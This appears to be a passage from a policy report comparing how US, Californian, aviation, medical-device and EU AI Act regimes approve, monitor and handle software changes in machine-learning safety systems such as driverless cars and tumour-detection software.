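The limit of 2,500 cars a year still allows a fleet large enough to be statistically useful. If 2,500 cars each drove 250 miles a day, they would take 440 days to cover the 275 million miles needed to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, provided no deaths occurred. NHTSA might therefore have some evidence about deaths by the end of the two-year exemption, but hardly any for most of that period.

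NHTSA can impose these conditions on Zoox only because its cars don't meet the existing standards and need an exemption. A competitor whose cars comply faces no such conditions. The agency expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it modernizes the old standards. If that happens before the performance standards are ready, companies like Zoox could also operate without these conditions, and NHTSA would again rely mainly on crash reports and recalls.

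The government has proposed other ways to fill the gap. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called for mandatory safety management systems, national data sharing and an end to limits on deployment. A draft House bill would require a safety case for driverless trucks, but Baker Donelson reports that efforts in Congress appear to have stalled. NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, in January 2025 but withdrew it in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

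### California's permits and noncompliance notices

States decide who may drive on their roads, and California uses this power to require the approval that federal law does not. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains the rules adopted in April, under which a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a safety case.

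The required 50,000 miles of driverless testing can expose a very bad system, but the department has to rely on the safety case to distinguish a good car from a mediocre one. A car with three times the injury crash rate of the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have a 57 per cent chance of completing the testing without an injury crash.

Besides crashes, California requires manufacturers to report their mileage, system failures, hard braking and cases where a car gets stuck. Several of these could serve as the kind of safety performance indicators Koopman recommends. Officials can use the mileage to calculate rates, which they cannot do with federal crash reports alone.

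Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's behaviour was dangerous. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department then investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the manufacturer cannot correct the problem. The department can therefore learn of errors without relying on the company to detect them. But the notices cover only what police officers see, so a change in their number may reflect a change in policing.

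The department can also limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or weather conditions and leave the rest of the permit in place. When it banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, the taxis could still drive on city streets, where the company had a much longer record.

### Aviation approves each version

Aircraft makers need approval both for a new design and for changes to it. The US FAA treats a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or anything else that matters for airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the manufacturer must show again that the affected parts comply. EASA makes a similar distinction and lets approved design organizations handle minor changes themselves. For retraining a model to count as a minor change, a manufacturer would have to show that it had no appreciable effect, which may take as much testing as a major change.

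The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA can assess a learned model as one version of a product, and any new version goes through the change process. A learning model would need some form of continuous assurance, for which there is no established method. EASA has a similar limit, so both authorities are starting with software that does not change in operation.

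The roadmap also stages deployment, moving from low-risk uses to more critical ones, but it initially limits the risk of each use rather than the number of vehicles. The FAA starts with functions, such as altitude advice, whose failure is unlikely to hurt anyone even if thousands of aircraft use them, while Zoox starts with a limited number of cars, each of which could kill a pedestrian on its first day.

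After approval, the manufacturer must still report certain failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing them, or to EASA within 72 hours of identifying a possible unsafe condition. The NTSB and its European counterparts investigate accidents independently, and they can criticize the authority that approved the aircraft because they played no part in the approval. The FAA, by contrast, had to decide after the first 737 MAX crash whether to ground a design it had certified.

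### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This resembles Downer's account of how regulators judge airliners, except that a device maker need not show that the older device has performed well in use. The FDA does not always require clinical data either, which helps explain why so many of the devices in the recall study had no reported clinical validation.

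Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model often could. Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022 to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's guidance, which it finalized in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. Software that marks possible tumours on lung scans could have a plan like this:

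1. **Description of the changes.** The company will retrain the model so that it also works with images from new types of scanner. The software will keep the same purpose and the same kind of patient.
2. **Modification protocol.** The company says in advance how it will collect images, retrain the model and test it. For instance, each new version must find at least 92 per cent of tumours in a separate set of 500, without raising more false alarms than the first version. If it fails, the company does not release it.
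3. **Impact assessment.** The company explains the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another, and how the tests would reveal harm.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release any version that follows it without a new application. Any change outside the plan needs the usual review.

The plan's value depends on how well its tests detect bad updates. A retrained model that really finds only 90 per cent of tumours would still have roughly an 8 per cent chance of reaching the 92 per cent threshold on a set of 500. If the company tried ten such models, each on a new set, the chance that at least one passed would be better than even. Reusing the same 500 tumours creates a different problem, because developers gradually adapt the model to that set. A good plan therefore has to limit repeated attempts as well as set a threshold.

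The threshold should also stay fixed. If each version could be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points without breaking the rule. US law guards against a related kind of drift. If a competitor seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a change plan, it must use the version of that device that existed before any changes under the plan.

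Change plans do not solve the statistical problem of retraining, so the FDA relies much more on the test protocol than on experience with earlier versions. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. Manufacturers investigate complaints first, and the FDA can inspect their work. No specialist body like the NTSB reconstructs how a missed tumour led to a death.

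### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds general duties for "high-risk" AI, but leaves most regulation of cars and aircraft to separate laws for those sectors. EU lawmakers only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. The Act applies more directly to learned components in many medical devices, and to AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas or electricity.

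Before such a system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For many medical devices, an independent organization called a notified body includes the AI in its assessment of the device. But the supplier of an AI system that controls a water network generally assesses its own system, so it demonstrates compliance in advance without an independent check.

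Suppliers must then collect data on how the system performs throughout its life, under a written monitoring plan. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They must investigate the incident themselves, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. Otherwise, a company that quickly retrains a faulty machine learning model may overwrite the version that investigators need to examine.

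The Act also allows planned changes to systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the supplier specified in the original assessment do not. The FDA's change plans follow the same principle, though under the Act a supplier that assesses its own system also judges its own plan.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as traffic and water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

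### The regimes compared

| Regime | Shown before use | Reported afterwards | Who investigates | When the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, driverless cars | Type approval; ability to drive safely and legally in stated conditions | Collisions and infractions (planned); yearly government report on the fleet | In-use regulator; separate no-blame inspectors | Not yet decided |
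| UN regulation No. 185 | Safety case, credible tests, safety management system | Initial, short-term and periodic reports | Approval authority | New approval if the change affects what the authority approved |
| United States, driverless cars | Manufacturer's own certification; in California also test miles and a safety case | Serious crashes; in California also mileage, failures and hard braking | NHTSA and state regulators; NTSB in selected cases | No federal approval; Zoox must disclose major releases |
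| Aviation (FAA and EASA) | Compliance of the whole design, with stricter demands for more critical functions | Certain failures and defects, within 24 or 72 hours | Independent accident investigators; the authority | Approval of the change, with more scrutiny if it is major |
| US medical devices | Usually equivalence to a device already on sale | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Manufacturer; FDA | New clearance for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them |
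| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2027 and 2028) | Conformity assessment, by the supplier or an independent body | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Supplier; national authorities | New assessment for substantial changes, unless planned from the start |

US federal law relies most on operating experience, which reflects the limits on what NHTSA can do more than a judgment that experience is better evidence. NHTSA has no power to approve cars before sale and, so far, no objective standard for driving, so it can do little about a poor detector until the detector causes problems. This system worked reasonably well when people did the driving and the states tested and licensed them. The manufacturer of a driverless car also supplies the driver, and California has in effect extended its driver licensing to companies.

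Of the regulatory regimes, aviation relies most on demonstrating safety in advance, partly because one failure can kill hundreds of people. It also uses operating experience most thoroughly. These practices reinforce each other, since slow and controlled changes keep old lessons valid, and independent investigators find where the approval process went wrong. Applying this approach to cars would probably mean fewer software updates than developers want.

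Great Britain and the UN forum want to approve the car first and then check the approval against experience. Neither expects crash statistics to decide the first approval, because they don't exist yet. This division fits the evidence on learned components better than relying on approval or monitoring alone, but it is untested. Nobody knows whether an authority will withdraw an approval over disappointing yearly figures when thousands of people depend on the cars and each incident has an explanation.

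For most devices, the FDA accepts a weaker demonstration of safety than aviation regulators do. One likely reason is that a doctor usually reviews the software's output before it affects the patient. This reason becomes less convincing as doctors come to rely on the software, or when the software acts alone, as in the later stages of the Utah pilot.

### What regulators and industry said they would support

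For *Safety assurance for automated driving systems that can adapt using machine learning* (2023), Stuart Ballingall, Majid Sarvi and Peter Sweatman interviewed experts from regulators and industry about driving systems whose safety-related behaviour can change in service. The interviewees strongly supported requiring developers to produce a safety case and operators to maintain a safety management plan for as long as the system is in use. They wanted to build on existing regulation rather than replace it.

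The experts in the study strongly supported letting machine learning change a system in service, as long as the changes stayed within boundaries that a regulator had approved in advance. They disagreed about whether a person should have to oversee each change. Because the study was qualitative and its experts were selected, it shows which ideas had support among people who would have to apply them, not how common those views were or whether the ideas would make cars safer.

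Regulators have since adopted much of this. The UN regulation includes both the safety case and the safety management system, and California now requires a safety case. Advance approval of changes has made less progress for cars. The interviewees anticipated two of the obstacles: regulators would need enough expertise to judge such systems and would have to keep it up to date, and someone would have to define the boundaries precisely enough for regulators to approve them.

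The second obstacle is harder to overcome for a car than for the tumour software. The tumour software's maker can state which scanners and patients it is for and test each version on scans with a known diagnosis. A plan for the pedestrian detector could require every new version to find 99.9 per cent of people in a protected set of recordings, but passing would prove little about kinds of pedestrian that nobody had recorded. Advance approval for a car would therefore probably also need safeguards for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum speed, a laser scanner that updates cannot alter, and a small first release of each version.
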